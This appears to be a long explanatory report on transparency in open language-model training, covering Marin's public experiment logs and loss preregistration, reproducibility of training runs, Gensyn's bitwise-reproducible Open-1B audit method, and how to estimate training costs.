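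A report written after a run depends on memory. In the retrospective on its first model, Marin warns that it wrote the text after the run and may have made minor errors. Its accounts of the 32B run differ slightly. Marin wrote in its working notes that the loss recovered about 6.5 billion tokens after a mid-run design change, but in the later retrospective it gave the figure as about 10 billion. The difference is about a hundred steps, at 33.6 million tokens per step. The two figures may refer to different moments, since the loss overshot before it settled, and readers can check the logged loss curve.

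Hindsight is a bigger problem than faulty memory. Once a run has succeeded, its developers can leave out failed attempts or present a lucky change as planned, and outsiders can't tell. Dated public entries make this much harder, and they let outsiders help while it is still useful. For example, Marin's developers added one of their safeguards on a tip from Luca Soldaini, who works on Ai2's OLMo models.

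Publishing a run's records live does not prevent tampering. Marin created its working notes on 25 June and last edited them on 7 October, so the finished page does not show which sentences date from June. A project can address this by having an outside archive keep dated copies. Invented figures are harder to rule out, because the developers' own program produces the numbers and an outsider can test them only by recomputing part of the training.

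### How Marin runs an experiment

Before each Marin experiment starts, someone opens a public issue, a numbered discussion page on the code-hosting site GitHub, and states the question or hypothesis. The experimenter then writes the configuration as code and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read and criticize before the project accepts it. This fixes the settings in advance and lets outsiders object before the project uses any computing time.

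After the review, Marin's software runs the experiment as a series of steps, each starting once the steps it depends on have finished. The loss and other figures appear live on Weights & Biases, a service that plots training metrics. The experimenter later adds a conclusion to the issue. According to Marin's description of the software, the record covers every step from raw data to final model, including failed experiments.

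Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links issues to their metrics and conclusions. One entry covers an experiment on whether letting the learning rate fall further in the cooldown would make the 8-billion-parameter model easier to train on instructions afterwards. The developers instead recorded that the model's raw output scores grew out of control late in the cooldown, and that a small penalty on their size, called z-loss, reduced the problem. A paper about the finished model might have omitted this experiment because it did not answer its original question. Marin used z-loss throughout the cooldown of its 32B model and again in its largest run.

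The index covers only experiments with at least one run or report, so ideas that the team dropped earlier are recorded only in the issues. The record is also large and scattered. Feuer points readers who want to reproduce Marin's Snowball model to GitHub and to the chat service Discord, where a decision may appear in the middle of a long conversation. Open Athena now offers a command-line tool for querying Marin's records. Projects that copy the method could make decisions easier to find by writing each important one into the issue, even if they reached it in a chat.

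### The troubled training of Marin 32B

The Marin 32B run went badly, and its developers logged it candidly. Hall admits that the team more or less guessed the settings and started training on whatever chips were free between reservations. According to the Google Open Source Blog, one person kept the run going on most days.

Marin's retrospective describes about 70,000 training steps that went roughly as expected except for frequent loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss that then fade. When the developers posted the loss curve, some outsiders told them that the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The developers carried on because the model recovered quickly each time and was well ahead of their earlier models for the same amount of computation.

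The team also tried three safeguards. Spikes usually followed steps with an unusually large gradient, so at about step 56,400 the team lowered the maximum gradient norm, above which gradients are scaled down, from 1.0 to 0.2. At about step 72,200 it added a similar limit on the update norm, set at two standard deviations above the average of the last 128 steps. The third safeguard skipped steps with extreme updates. These measures made the spikes milder but did not stop them. The team accidentally switched off the update limit between about steps 74,000 and 80,000, and it acknowledges that this may have made the instability worse.

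After a spike around step 80,000, the loss did not return to its old level. The team went back to the checkpoint from that step and tried to save the run without changing the model's design. First it rebuilt the optimizer state to give the update limit a valid history. This stabilized the gradients for a few thousand steps before the spikes came back. Then it switched from its usual optimizer, AdamW, to a newer one called Muon. The loss looked good at first but later began to climb.

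The change that worked was QK-norm, which alters how the model relates one token to another. For each token, the model computes a query q and a key k, both lists of d numbers. The score

s = (q · k) / √d

determines how much the token with the query draws on the token with the key. If q and k grow during training, the scores can become so large that nearly all the weight goes to a single token, and a small change in the parameters may then shift it abruptly to another. QK-norm first divides each list by the square root of the average of its squared entries, so that a typical entry has a size of about 1. In Marin 32B, d is 128, which limits the score to √128, or about 11.3, before any scaling that the model learns.

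The team copied the weights from step 80,000 into the new design and raised the learning rate gradually over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped once, recovered within a few hundred steps, and didn't spike again. The developers had known about QK-norm from the start but thought it unnecessary, because their 8B model and a trial with 70 billion parameters had been stable. They note that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it, so better settings might also have worked. Readers can tell from the log that QK-norm rescued this run, but not whether the original design was bound to fail.

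After another 80,000 steps, the team began the cooldown. The first attempt, called Bison, had two faults. One was the contamination with GSM8K questions, which got in because the cluster still held a copy of the dataset made before the developers excluded the test file. The resulting score was about 22 points below that of the weakest model in the comparison.

The other fault was in the shuffle. Marin's program chose the position of each piece of text with the formula

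p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N,

where N is the number of pieces and a has no common factor with N. Every piece appears exactly once, and the program can compute any position without storing a list. But the order is regular. With N = 10, a = 3 and b = 0, it runs 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. With an unlucky a and files that group similar text together, the model reads long stretches of related material. Near step 190,000 the training loss moved to a different level although nobody had changed the mix, while the loss on held-out text stayed the same.

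The team abandoned Bison, went back to step 160,000 and ran a second cooldown, Mantis. Mantis replaced the contaminated mathematics data and used a Feistel shuffle, which splits the binary digits of each position into two halves and scrambles them repeatedly with numeric keys. Anyone with the keys can still compute the whole data order.

| Part of the run | Steps | Tokens | Used in the final model |
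|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 0 to 80,000 | 2.679 trillion | Yes |
| Failed repairs | Short restarts from 80,000 | About 0.02 trillion | No |
| With QK-norm | 80,000 to 160,000 | 2.684 trillion | Yes |
| Bison cooldown | 160,000 to 192,000 | 1.074 trillion | No |
| Mantis cooldown | 160,000 to 192,000 | 1.074 trillion | Yes |

The final model was trained on 6.437 trillion tokens, but Marin processed about 7.5 trillion, so roughly one token in seven went into work that the team discarded. Anyone can check these totals from the logged settings. For example, 80,000 steps of 8,192 sequences with 4,096 tokens each come to 2.684 trillion tokens.

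Mantis raised the average over 19 benchmarks from 63.0 to 65.2; Ai2's OLMo 2 32B scored 63.2. The developers write that both faults disappeared. However, the GSM8K score rose only from 54.7 to 69.1, below all four models from other developers in the comparison, so contamination explains only part of the weakness in mathematics. On HumanEval, a programming test, the score rose from 29.3 to 42.7, but Mantis used a different shuffle, different mathematics data and extra Python code. The team did not test these changes separately, so the cause of the gain is unclear. Outsiders know this only because Marin kept the record of the failed cooldown.

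### Predicting the loss before training

During the 32B run, advice about the spikes was contradictory partly because there was no agreed curve to compare the loss with. Marin now publishes a prediction before each big run and calls this preregistration, after the practice in medicine and psychology of registering a hypothesis before collecting data.

The method relies on scaling laws, the observation that loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as training computation grows. A common form is

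L(C) = E + A · C^(−α),

where C is the total FLOP, E is the loss that would remain however much computation a team spent, and A and α are numbers fitted to past results. The developers choose several small budgets and train models of different sizes at each one. They note the best loss for each budget, fit the curve to those points, and extend it to the budget of the planned run. They then publish the predicted loss and start training.

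The curve is useful only if the small runs and the large one are equally well tuned, so the settings must also follow a rule. Marin worked one out for Delphi, a set of models it trained for this purpose with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Longer runs need a lower learning rate, and Marin's *About Delphi* gives the correction as (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest Delphi model, trained on 628 billion tokens, this correction alone cuts the learning rate to about a fifth.

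That model has 25 billion parameters. Marin predicted its final loss in advance from runs that used 300 times less computation, and the prediction was within 0.2 percent of the actual loss. The team has published the data behind its charts, with a link from every point to the log of the run that produced it, so outsiders can fit the curve themselves and see whether the prediction depends on which runs Marin included.

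The next test was Marin's 129B mixture-of-experts model. Liang (2026) gave the predicted loss as 2.252 in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. Hall reports that the final loss was within 1 percent of the prediction, or between about 2.23 and 2.27. Dial reports the same accuracy for Snowball and no loss spikes in either run.

A 1 percent error in predicted loss can correspond to a much larger difference in computation, because loss changes slowly at this scale. If ten times the computation lowers the loss by 10 percent, a run that finishes 1 percent above its predicted loss has done about as well as predicted for a run with a fifth less computation. An error of 0.2 percent would correspond to about 4 percent of the computation. By that standard, the Delphi result is impressive, but an error of 1 percent could hide a moderate inefficiency. A project that preregisters a loss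 should also preregister how large an error it would count as a failure.

### Marin 535B-A23B

Marin started its largest run in August 2026 on 768 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips. A foundation set up by Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, and his wife Lori paid for the chips. By the rule of thumb, the run takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 23 billion active parameters × 18 trillion tokens), 25 times that of the 129B run.

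Dial, who led work on the design and training recipe, describes a strong preference for safe choices. The chips arrived on 15 July, and the team wanted the best model it could have by December. It planned about 25 days of preparation, 80 days of training and 15 days in reserve. Every week, it asked whether another week of making the software faster would produce a better model than starting at once. The two previous runs had been stable, so the expected gain from a new idea had to justify giving up that evidence. Preregistration added to the caution because Dial thinks a forecast is meaningful only for a design the team expects to scale predictably. A lab that wants its predictions to come true therefore has a reason to avoid unfamiliar designs, even if some of them would be better.

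The team made several choices in response to earlier problems. The model uses QK-norm from the first step. It also uses z-loss, because the loss diverged without it in tests of long training runs. The team set the learning rate with a formula fitted to small runs, which accounts for the number of training tokens, the width of the model and the batch size.

In the month before launch, the developers used the new chips as heavily as they could and checked the plots by hand for anything strange. In about one run in ten, at about one step in 10,000, the recorded size of the output layer collapsed because the program made an error in a calculation split across chips. Another problem appeared only when they slightly raised the learning rate of the embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers. At the normal rate, the table's largest gradient spike was about 6 times the median. At 1.2 times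 the normal rate it was about 60 times the median, and at 1.4 times about 700. Each problem has its own public issue, so other teams can look for the same faults in their programs.

Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced that pretraining would end on 1 December and linked to a public prediction of the model's loss on Paloma, a benchmark of held-out text from many sources. The team based the prediction on runs 300 times smaller. Readers could follow the run on GitHub, Weights & Biases and a separate dashboard. In early September, about two weeks into training, Hall called the run "almost boringly" smooth and in line with predictions. Chips sometimes failed, but the system restarted the run automatically, and the team had not needed to set up emergency alerts for the people on call.

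Pretraining ended on 5 November, 26 days before the announced date, after the full 18 trillion tokens. Dial has since published the training loss for every logged step. The loss curve marks five changes during the run: a new way of passing tokens between the chips that hold different experts, an update to the data mix, a planned second phase of the mix, and two extensions of the context window, first from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens and then to 65,000.

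Whether the prediction held is still unconfirmed. The training curve cannot show this because the data mix changed during the run, so the test is the finished model's score on Paloma, whose texts stay the same. The run did meet its targets for time and length, and it finished at a scale Marin had never attempted.

Open Athena called its prediction a "lower bound" on performance because the team intended to keep improving the model during the run. If the Paloma score is better than predicted, the scaling law may have been accurate and the improvements may have helped, or the law may have been too pessimistic. Only a worse score would count clearly against the forecast. The forecast would be easier to test if the team publicly updated it at each change, before seeing the effect.

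### What a predicted loss leaves out

A preregistered loss tests whether developers understand their training process, not whether the model is useful or safe. A run can match its predicted loss even if its training data contains test questions. Loss is related to ability, but only loosely, even for developers with far more experience of large runs. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes loss on held-out text as an industry-wide measure of progress, and reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its recent models. These figures cannot be compared with Marin's 2.252 because they come from OpenAI's own test data. OpenAI links the latest drop to major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, but says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

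Loss on pretraining text also doesn't measure the effect of post-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do much more. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A loss prediction for a base model like Marin 535B-A23B is therefore a poor guide to what the model will be able to do after months of reinforcement learning.

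Marin has tried to narrow the gap by also using Delphi to predict benchmark scores. Small models mostly guess on difficult tests, so below about 10²¹ FLOP their accuracy stays near chance and shows no trend to which a scaling law could be fitted. Marin instead measures the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, which improves smoothly even while accuracy does not. It extends that trend to the larger compute budget, then converts the result into an expected accuracy using a curve fitted to other models. It has done this for general knowledge, programming and school mathematics. None of these tests measures whether a model will help someone build a weapon or deceive its user, and Marin notes that its Delphi models have had no safety training.

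## Checking that the published recipe produced the model

Training logs and loss predictions come from the developers, so an outsider who wants independent evidence has to run the recipe. The outsider can then test whether the published code runs, whether it produces a similar model, and whether it produces an identical one. Only an identical result can rule out undisclosed additions to the training data, such as text that plants a backdoor.

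### Getting the code to run

Research code often fails when other people run it. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) describes an attempt to reproduce 30 highly cited AI studies. The team dropped eight because the data or hardware was practically impossible to obtain. Of the remaining 22, it fully reproduced six and partly reproduced five. It at least partly reproduced 86 percent of the studies that shared both code and data, compared with an estimated 33 percent of those that shared only data. Success was also more closely tied to good documentation of the data than of the code, which is another reason to publish a detailed manifest.

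These were AI studies of all kinds. A study that pretrained a large language model would usually have been among the eight the team dropped, since few outsiders can get the hardware. The Reproducible AI Initiative, which the company TReqs runs partly to try out its own tools, reruns open models and publishes both failures and successes. Its recent work is on nanoGPT, a very small model people mostly use for learning.

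Code that runs may still produce a different model from the released one. NVIDIA's public code for Nemotron 3 Super does so by design, because it trains only on the data that the company could release. Other developers may publish the missing data later. The European consortium OpenEuroLLM released its Prelude 9B model on 2 December 2026 with checkpoints, logs, code and the data for the main training phase. According to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026), the consortium is still preparing the data for the final phase. Until it publishes that data, outsiders can repeat the main phase and compare the result with a checkpoint, but they cannot rebuild the finished model.

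### How similar two honest runs are

Anyone who repeats a training run has to decide how much difference from the original to accept. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the best public evidence. It retrained EleutherAI's Pythia models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using the original code, data and settings. Only the random seed changed, which determines the initial parameters and how the program packs documents into batches. With the original runs, this gave ten runs for each size and about 7,000 checkpoints.

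Overall accuracy barely depended on the seed, but the individual answers did. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It settled at about 0.5 early in training and stayed there. On a test with four choices and c = 0.25, a kappa of 0.5 means that the models give the same answer to 62.5 percent of the questions, so two models with equal scores can disagree on more than a third of them. Agreement was highest, at about 0.7, around step 1,000, when the models were still poor. The researchers suspect that they all chose the same wrong default answers at that point.

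Larger models may agree more because they guess less often, but the largest models in these experiments have only 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another group that trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds but did not release the checkpoints.

Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had loss spikes and sudden drops in accuracy, although only the seed differed. A disappointing rerun is therefore weak evidence that the developers misreported their recipe. Checkpoints can help identify a bad seed, because parameter statistics in both of these runs departed from the usual pattern long before accuracy fell. They are less useful for stopping a bad run early, because the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict the final result reliably.

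Scores on gender-bias tests varied a great deal between seeds. The researchers attribute this to unreliable tests, some of them too small, and doubt that the models differed that much in bias. An outsider whose rerun gets a different bias score should therefore consider whether the test is unreliable before suspecting that the developers published the wrong recipe.

If the scores from repeated runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation s, the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of √2 · s, so a gap of more than about 2.8 s deserves an explanation. Most projects can afford only one large run and don't know s. They could at least train a small version of the model with several seeds and publish the spread of scores.

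Without repeating the training run, outsiders can compare a model with reference models trained in a standard way. *open-sci-ref-0.01* (2025) provides such models, along with their intermediate checkpoints, logs and code. They have 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on eight public datasets, with up to one trillion tokens. To check its training procedure, the team compared its largest models with Hugging Face models of the same size. On FineWeb-Edu, the average scores were 54.9 and 54.1 percent, although Hugging Face had used 350 billion tokens and the open-sci-ref team only 300 billion. On the older C4, the scores were 54.8 and 50.6. Scores from two competent teams can thus differ by four points with the same dataset and model size, so a gap of that size between a model and its reference is hard to interpret.

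Changing the dataset can have a larger effect. Trained on one trillion tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 66 percent with NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC-HQ and 56 percent with FineWeb-Edu. Most of the difference comes from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. The team thinks the model learned to handle the MMLU format from generated, instruction-like text in NVIDIA's dataset. If a developer secretly swapped in a whole dataset of this kind, a comparison with the reference models would probably reveal it, but the comparison would not reveal a few added documents. The largest reference model also has only 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest fully open models.

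A similar loss is no better as proof. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes growing a small model in stages into a 120-billion-parameter mixture of experts on a single eight-chip server. Several mistakes along the way produced a believable loss and checkpoint even though something the run depended on had already broken. A rerun with a similar loss could hide such a mistake too. Shravan marks which claims rest on released files, which on saved logs, and which on records that nobody saved permanently. Other projects could label their claims this way with little effort, which would show auditors where to begin.

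### Why identical reruns normally fail

Using the same seed, code and data is not enough to get the same model, mainly because rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real chips have the same problem. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, 256 + 1 + 1 comes to either 256 or 258, depending on the order.

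Training involves a huge number of such sums. A graphics chip splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combines the parts in a pattern that depends on the chip's design, while an ordinary processor may add the numbers in sequence. The resulting parameters differ slightly, and the next training step starts from those slightly different parameters.

Chips also differ in how they carry out a single operation. Some compute a × b + c and round once at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With rounding to three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0.0001 on a chip that rounds once. On a chip that rounds twice, the product 1.0201 becomes 1.02 and the result is 0. Apple's graphics chips replace extremely small numbers with zero, whereas NVIDIA's keep them by default. Manufacturers also supply their own random number generators,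 so the same seed produces different numbers on different chips.

The size of the cluster also affects the result. In ordinary training software, each chip has its own share of the files and its own random generator, so adding chips changes the order in which the model reads the text. The order in which the cluster adds gradients also depends on the number of chips and how the communication software connects them. Donaghy and colleagues found that adding the gradients on one device came within about one part in 100 billion of the result from NVIDIA's standard communication library, but did not match it exactly.

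Many training programs offer a "deterministic mode", which makes a computation give the same result each time on the same machine, but not on a different type of chip. An auditor without the developer's cluster needs bitwise reproducibility across hardware, which is much harder to achieve.

### Checks that tolerate rounding

An auditor can instead accept an approximate match. In proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, the developer gives the auditor checkpoints and the order of the training data. The auditor repeats selected stretches of training and accepts the run if the recomputed parameters lie within a fixed distance of the published ones. Proof-of-training-data applies the idea to the dataset, and includes tests of whether the model predicts the declared text as well as it should if it was trained on that text.

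Both methods show only that an honest run is probable. The permitted distance must be large enough for honest results from other chips to pass, so a developer can hide any change that moves the parameters by less than that distance. Statistical tests of the dataset are better at detecting that a large part is missing than that a few pages have been added, yet Donaghy and colleagues cite evidence that a few documents are enough to plant a backdoor. Both methods are still useful because they work with ordinary training software and would catch a developer who invented a whole dataset.

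Researchers had repeated training runs exactly on a small scale before Open-1B. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports identical results on three types of NVIDIA chip for an image model with 23 million parameters and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. If the developer and the auditor end with different models, the method also lets them find the first step on which they differ. They compare their records halfway through the run, then halfway through the part where the disagreement must have begun, and so on. For a run of 80,000 steps this takes about 17 comparisons, after which a referee has to recompute only that one step to settle the dispute.

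### How Open-1B makes every step repeatable

Open-1B applies the same principle to a model with 1.61 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as that version of GPT-2. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens with 48 NVIDIA H100 chips in six rented servers. The run took 80,957 steps over 29.5 days, 27.8 of them spent training.

Gensyn's library RepOps carries out the arithmetic. It performs every sum in one fixed order on all supported hardware, even when the chip could add faster in another. It always rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. It also sets extremely small numbers to zero everywhere, because Apple's chips do so and the others can be made to follow. Random numbers come from a counter-based generator, in which

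r_i = f(seed, i).

The i-th random number depends only on the seed and i, so it is the same whichever chip computes it and however many chips share the work. Gensyn generates the initial parameters this way. The only random element in training itself is the order of the data.

To fix that order, the program defines one stream of text for the whole run before dividing it among the chips. One random generator chooses which source supplies the next document. Others shuffle the files of each source and the documents in each file. The program joins the chosen documents and cuts them into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. With R chips, chip r receives every window m for which

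m mod R = r.

Counting from zero, window 60 goes to chip 12 in a cluster of 48 and to chip 4 in a cluster of 8, but the stream stays the same. When the run restarts, the program uses a small record of its position in the stream to continue where it stopped.

The cluster must also combine the gradients in a fixed order. In the main part of the run, each chip adds the gradients from six small batches. Each server then adds the totals of its eight chips in ascending order. Finally, the six servers combine their results in pairs, as

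((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6).

Even an average can come out differently on different chips. Ordinary processors divide by a number directly, while NVIDIA's chips multiply by its rounded reciprocal, which can give a different result for divisors such as 6. Gensyn therefore calculates the reciprocal once and multiplies by it everywhere.

At each step, the program computes hashes of the batch, parameters, gradients and optimizer state. Gensyn also saved and published a checkpoint every 100 steps.

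To check a step, an auditor loads the state just before it, rebuilds the batch, and has one device do the work of the 48 chips, one after another. The device combines the gradients in the original order, updates the parameters and compares the resulting hash with the published one. It must copy the original layout of six servers with eight chips each, because a different grouping would change the rounding. The audit program runs on NVIDIA chips, ordinary processors and Apple computers.

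Gensyn did a limited test of the hashes during training. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments. After each interruption, the team went back to the last checkpoint and confirmed that the repeated steps gave the same hashes as before. This shows that the cluster could repeat its own work, which is a much easier test than getting the same result on a different type of machine.

### The price of exactness

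Gensyn measured the overhead by training the same architecture on the same data stream with PyTorch, the most widely used training software. All the figures below are for the six servers.

| Software | Tokens per second | Times slower than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 1,136,000 | 1 |
| RepOps, 16-bit, no hashing | 129,100 | 8.8 |
| RepOps, 8-bit, no hashing | 217,500 | 5.2 |
| RepOps, 8-bit, hashing at every step | 169,400 | 6.7 |

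Donaghy and colleagues put the slowdown at about five times, but the released run used hashing, so 6.7 times is the better figure for that run. This figure also fits the run's length, since 400 billion tokens in 27.8 days is about 167,000 per second. At the measured PyTorch speed, the same chips would have finished in about four days. Hashing takes about 6 seconds of each 28-second step because the program first copies the data from the graphics chips to the server's main processor. Gensyn expects to remove nearly all of this delay by computing the hashes on the graphics chips.

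The comparison favours RepOps in two ways. First, the servers had a slow connection, which held PyTorch back more because it finished its calculations sooner and spent a larger share of its time waiting. On a single server, without hashing, RepOps was 6.8 times slower. Second, RepOps did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, while PyTorch used 16-bit numbers. When both used 16-bit numbers, RepOps was 12.2 times slower on one server. These figures are a better starting point for planning a larger run than the headline figure of five, though faster code could bring them down.

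Gensyn chose 8-bit arithmetic to save time, and this probably made the model worse. The model's training loss drifted away from that of the 16-bit PyTorch version, and the two ended about 0.2 apart. If the 8-bit version had the higher loss, as one would expect, the gap is considerable. Lowering the loss by 0.2 would take roughly five times as many tokens, according to the curve Gensyn fitted to its held-out loss, although this extrapolates well beyond the data.

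Exactness also limits how developers can repair a run. In low-precision training, developers often treat instability by rounding numbers up or down at random, so that the errors cancel on average. Gensyn avoided this because it would have had to build its special random generator into the optimizer. When the rounding scheme for the parameters became unstable in an early trial, the team instead recalculated the scale of the 8-bit numbers at every step, which takes about 2 percent of the running time.

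The finished model is weak for its size. On a set of ten benchmarks, it averages 25.4 percent, against 31.9 for Ai2's OLMo 2 1B after pretraining. Donaghy and colleagues point out that OLMo 2 1B trained on ten times as many tokens, but that is probably only part of the reason. On HellaSwag, which asks models to choose a sensible continuation of a short text, Open-1B scores 48.6 percent. The largest model in *open-sci-ref-0.01* scores 63 after training on 300 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, fewer than Open-1B had. The comparison is rough, because the two teams tested their models under different rules and the open-sci-ref model has about 50 percent more parameters, not counting token embeddings. But a gap of 14 points suggests that the 8-bit arithmetic or other parts of the recipe also hurt performance.

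### Who would audit 80,957 steps

In the main part of the run, a step took 28.0 seconds on 48 chips, or about 22 minutes of work for one H100. At that rate, repeating the whole run on one chip would take more than three and a half years. A single chip would not have to wait for other servers, but even at the speed per chip that Gensyn measured on one server, the run would take about two and a half years, and a laptop would take far longer.

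Gensyn therefore proposes to share the work among many auditors, each certifying some of the steps. An auditor can directly check only the first step after a checkpoint. To check the last step before the next checkpoint, they must first repeat the 99 steps in between, which would take an H100 about 37 hours at the cluster's rate. It makes more sense to give each auditor a whole interval between checkpoints. There are 810 intervals, so 810 people with one H100 each could audit the run in a few days, apart from some longer steps near the end.

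A partial audit gives much weaker assurance than a full one. If auditors check a randomly chosen half of the intervals and the developer tampered with one, they have an even chance of missing it. With five altered intervals, the chance of missing all of them falls to about 3 percent. Random checks are therefore likely to catch a developer who used extra data throughout the run, but could easily miss a few documents inserted at a single point. To rule that out, auditors must check every interval and confirm that each one ends in the state from which the next begins. Someone has to coordinate the work and publish which intervals remain unchecked.

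A hash published by the developer does not prove a model's origin until others have recomputed the steps behind it, although Donaghy and colleagues write that the single hash at the end of the run "definitively proves" that origin. The hash does prevent the developer from later changing its account of the run unnoticed, a safeguard most projects lack.

### Weak points of the audit

No outside group appears to have published an audit of Open-1B. *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* (Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues, 2026), which presents the method, won the best poster award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. Most of that team work at Gensyn, and the award does not show that anyone checked this particular run.

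The auditors would also depend on Gensyn's software. Donaghy and colleagues list RepOps among what they provide but call it proprietary. If the library contained an error, an auditor running it on independent hardware would reproduce that error, and the hashes would still match. A second team could guard against this by writing its own version of the operations. Microsoft's open-source library *RepDL* also aims for exact repetition across machines, but it could reproduce Open-1B's hashes only if it performed every operation in the same order as RepOps. Projects that want to be auditable should publish the exact rules of the arithmetic along with the model.

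Gensyn has a commercial reason to promote exact repetition. Its *Verde* explains that RepOps came out of the company's plan for a market where strangers rent out computing power and customers need to verify their work. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* describes a network with its own digital currency, where AI models determine the outcome of bets and anyone can rerun the decision. The company also offers a tool for repeating a model's answers exactly. Ortega, Decker and Boneville name evaluation as the tool's first use, since a team whose benchmark score has changed can rerun the same job and rule out a difference in software. Gensyn's commercial interest makes an audit from outside the company more valuable, though it is no objection to a method that others can test.

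Even a complete audit would cover only the path to the released model. Before its final run, Gensyn made an attempt in which gradients began to grow after about 116 billion tokens. Auditors could not learn about such attempts from the released run's hashes. In principle, a developer could train several models with different seeds and publish the one with the most convenient behaviour, and every step would still pass the audit. A public log of all runs, like the one Marin keeps, helps with this problem and so complements the hashes.

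An audit also cannot ensure that the training data is good. It can only establish which roughly 295 million documents the model was trained on, not what the model learned from them. The paper nevertheless claims that an audit lets auditors be certain which biases may be present. Gensyn combined four public datasets, relied mostly on their creators' filtering, and did not remove documents duplicated across the datasets. Any test questions or planted passages in those datasets would be part of the verified recipe.

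The audit covers pretraining, but most people use models that have also gone through post-training. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because one program usually generates the model's attempts and another updates its parameters. The two programs round numbers differently, and small mismatches can grow into unstable training. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrates a partial solution on Qwen3 1.7B, an open-weight model. When both programs were made to compute exactly the same probabilities, the model earned higher rewards over 100 steps than when they differed. This result covers two programs within one run. An outside auditor would also need the same result on other hardware and a saved copy of everything the model received from its test environment, such as search results that may have since changed.

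## Working out what an open run costs and who pays

Repeating a training run takes about as much computing as the original did, so an auditor who wants to rerun a model and a developer who wants to train a new one both start by calculating the final-run cost. This covers only the run that produces the released model. The development cost, which few projects publish, is much larger because it also includes experiments, failed runs, data work and staff.

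### From parameters to dollars

The calculation has three steps. The rule of thumb 6 × N × D gives the total FLOP from the number of active parameters and the number of tokens. The second step converts FLOP into chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one AI processor used for one hour:

chip-hours = total FLOP / (3,600 × P × u).

P is the chip's peak speed in operations per second, and u is the utilisation, the share of that speed that training uses. Papers call this model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). The third step is to multiply the chip-hours by a price.

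For the 16-bit numbers common in training, the peak speed is 312 trillion operations per second for NVIDIA's A100, 989 trillion for the H100 and about 2,500 trillion for each graphics chip in a GB200 system. Manufacturers often advertise twice these speeds, but the higher figures apply only when half the numbers in a matrix are zero. Ordinary training doesn't meet that condition, so calculating utilisation from the advertised figure gives half the real value.

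Olmo 3 32B is a good model for practising the method because Ai2 published both its speed and its running time. Each H100 processed 1,960 tokens per second. The rule of thumb converts this to 6 × 32 billion × 1,960, or 376 trillion operations per second, which is 38 percent of the chip's peak. Ai2 reports roughly 41 percent utilisation, probably because it also counts the operations that relate tokens to one another, which the rule omits. Using the rule with a published utilisation therefore tends to slightly underestimate chip-hours.

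At 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, the main pretraining phase of 5.5 trillion tokens should have taken 780,000 H100-hours. It took about 977,000 because crashes, restarts and other engineering problems slowed the cluster. About a fifth of the time was lost, which brought utilisation over the whole phase closer to 30 percent. At that utilisation, an H100 performs about 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs roughly a million H100-hours. This rate is safer for a first estimate than the speed measured when the cluster is running smoothly.

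Estimating the cost of training a mixture-of-experts model takes more care. The amount of arithmetic depends on the number of active parameters, but the cluster must store, synchronize and update all the parameters. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes early tests at Ai2 in which training slowed as the team added experts, although the useful work per token hardly changed. Discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later cut peak memory use by about a quarter, but also reduced training speed by about a fifth.

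Hall reports a similar gap at Marin. Its 129-billion-parameter mixture of experts was 6.7 times as efficient in theory as the team's earlier recipe, which used every parameter for every token, but only 3.6 times as efficient on the team's chips. An estimate based on FLOP alone would have overstated the efficiency gain by almost a factor of two. A cost estimate should therefore take its utilisation figure from a model of the same kind, trained on the same kind of chip.

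### Choosing a price

The price per GPU-hour can change the estimated cost more than any other input. Ai2 used $2 per H100-hour. The draft *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, whose examples date from around the start of 2026, gives $36 an hour for a cloud server with eight H100s, or $4.50 per chip. At that price, Ai2's stated cost of $2.75 million for Olmo 3 32B would be $6.2 million.

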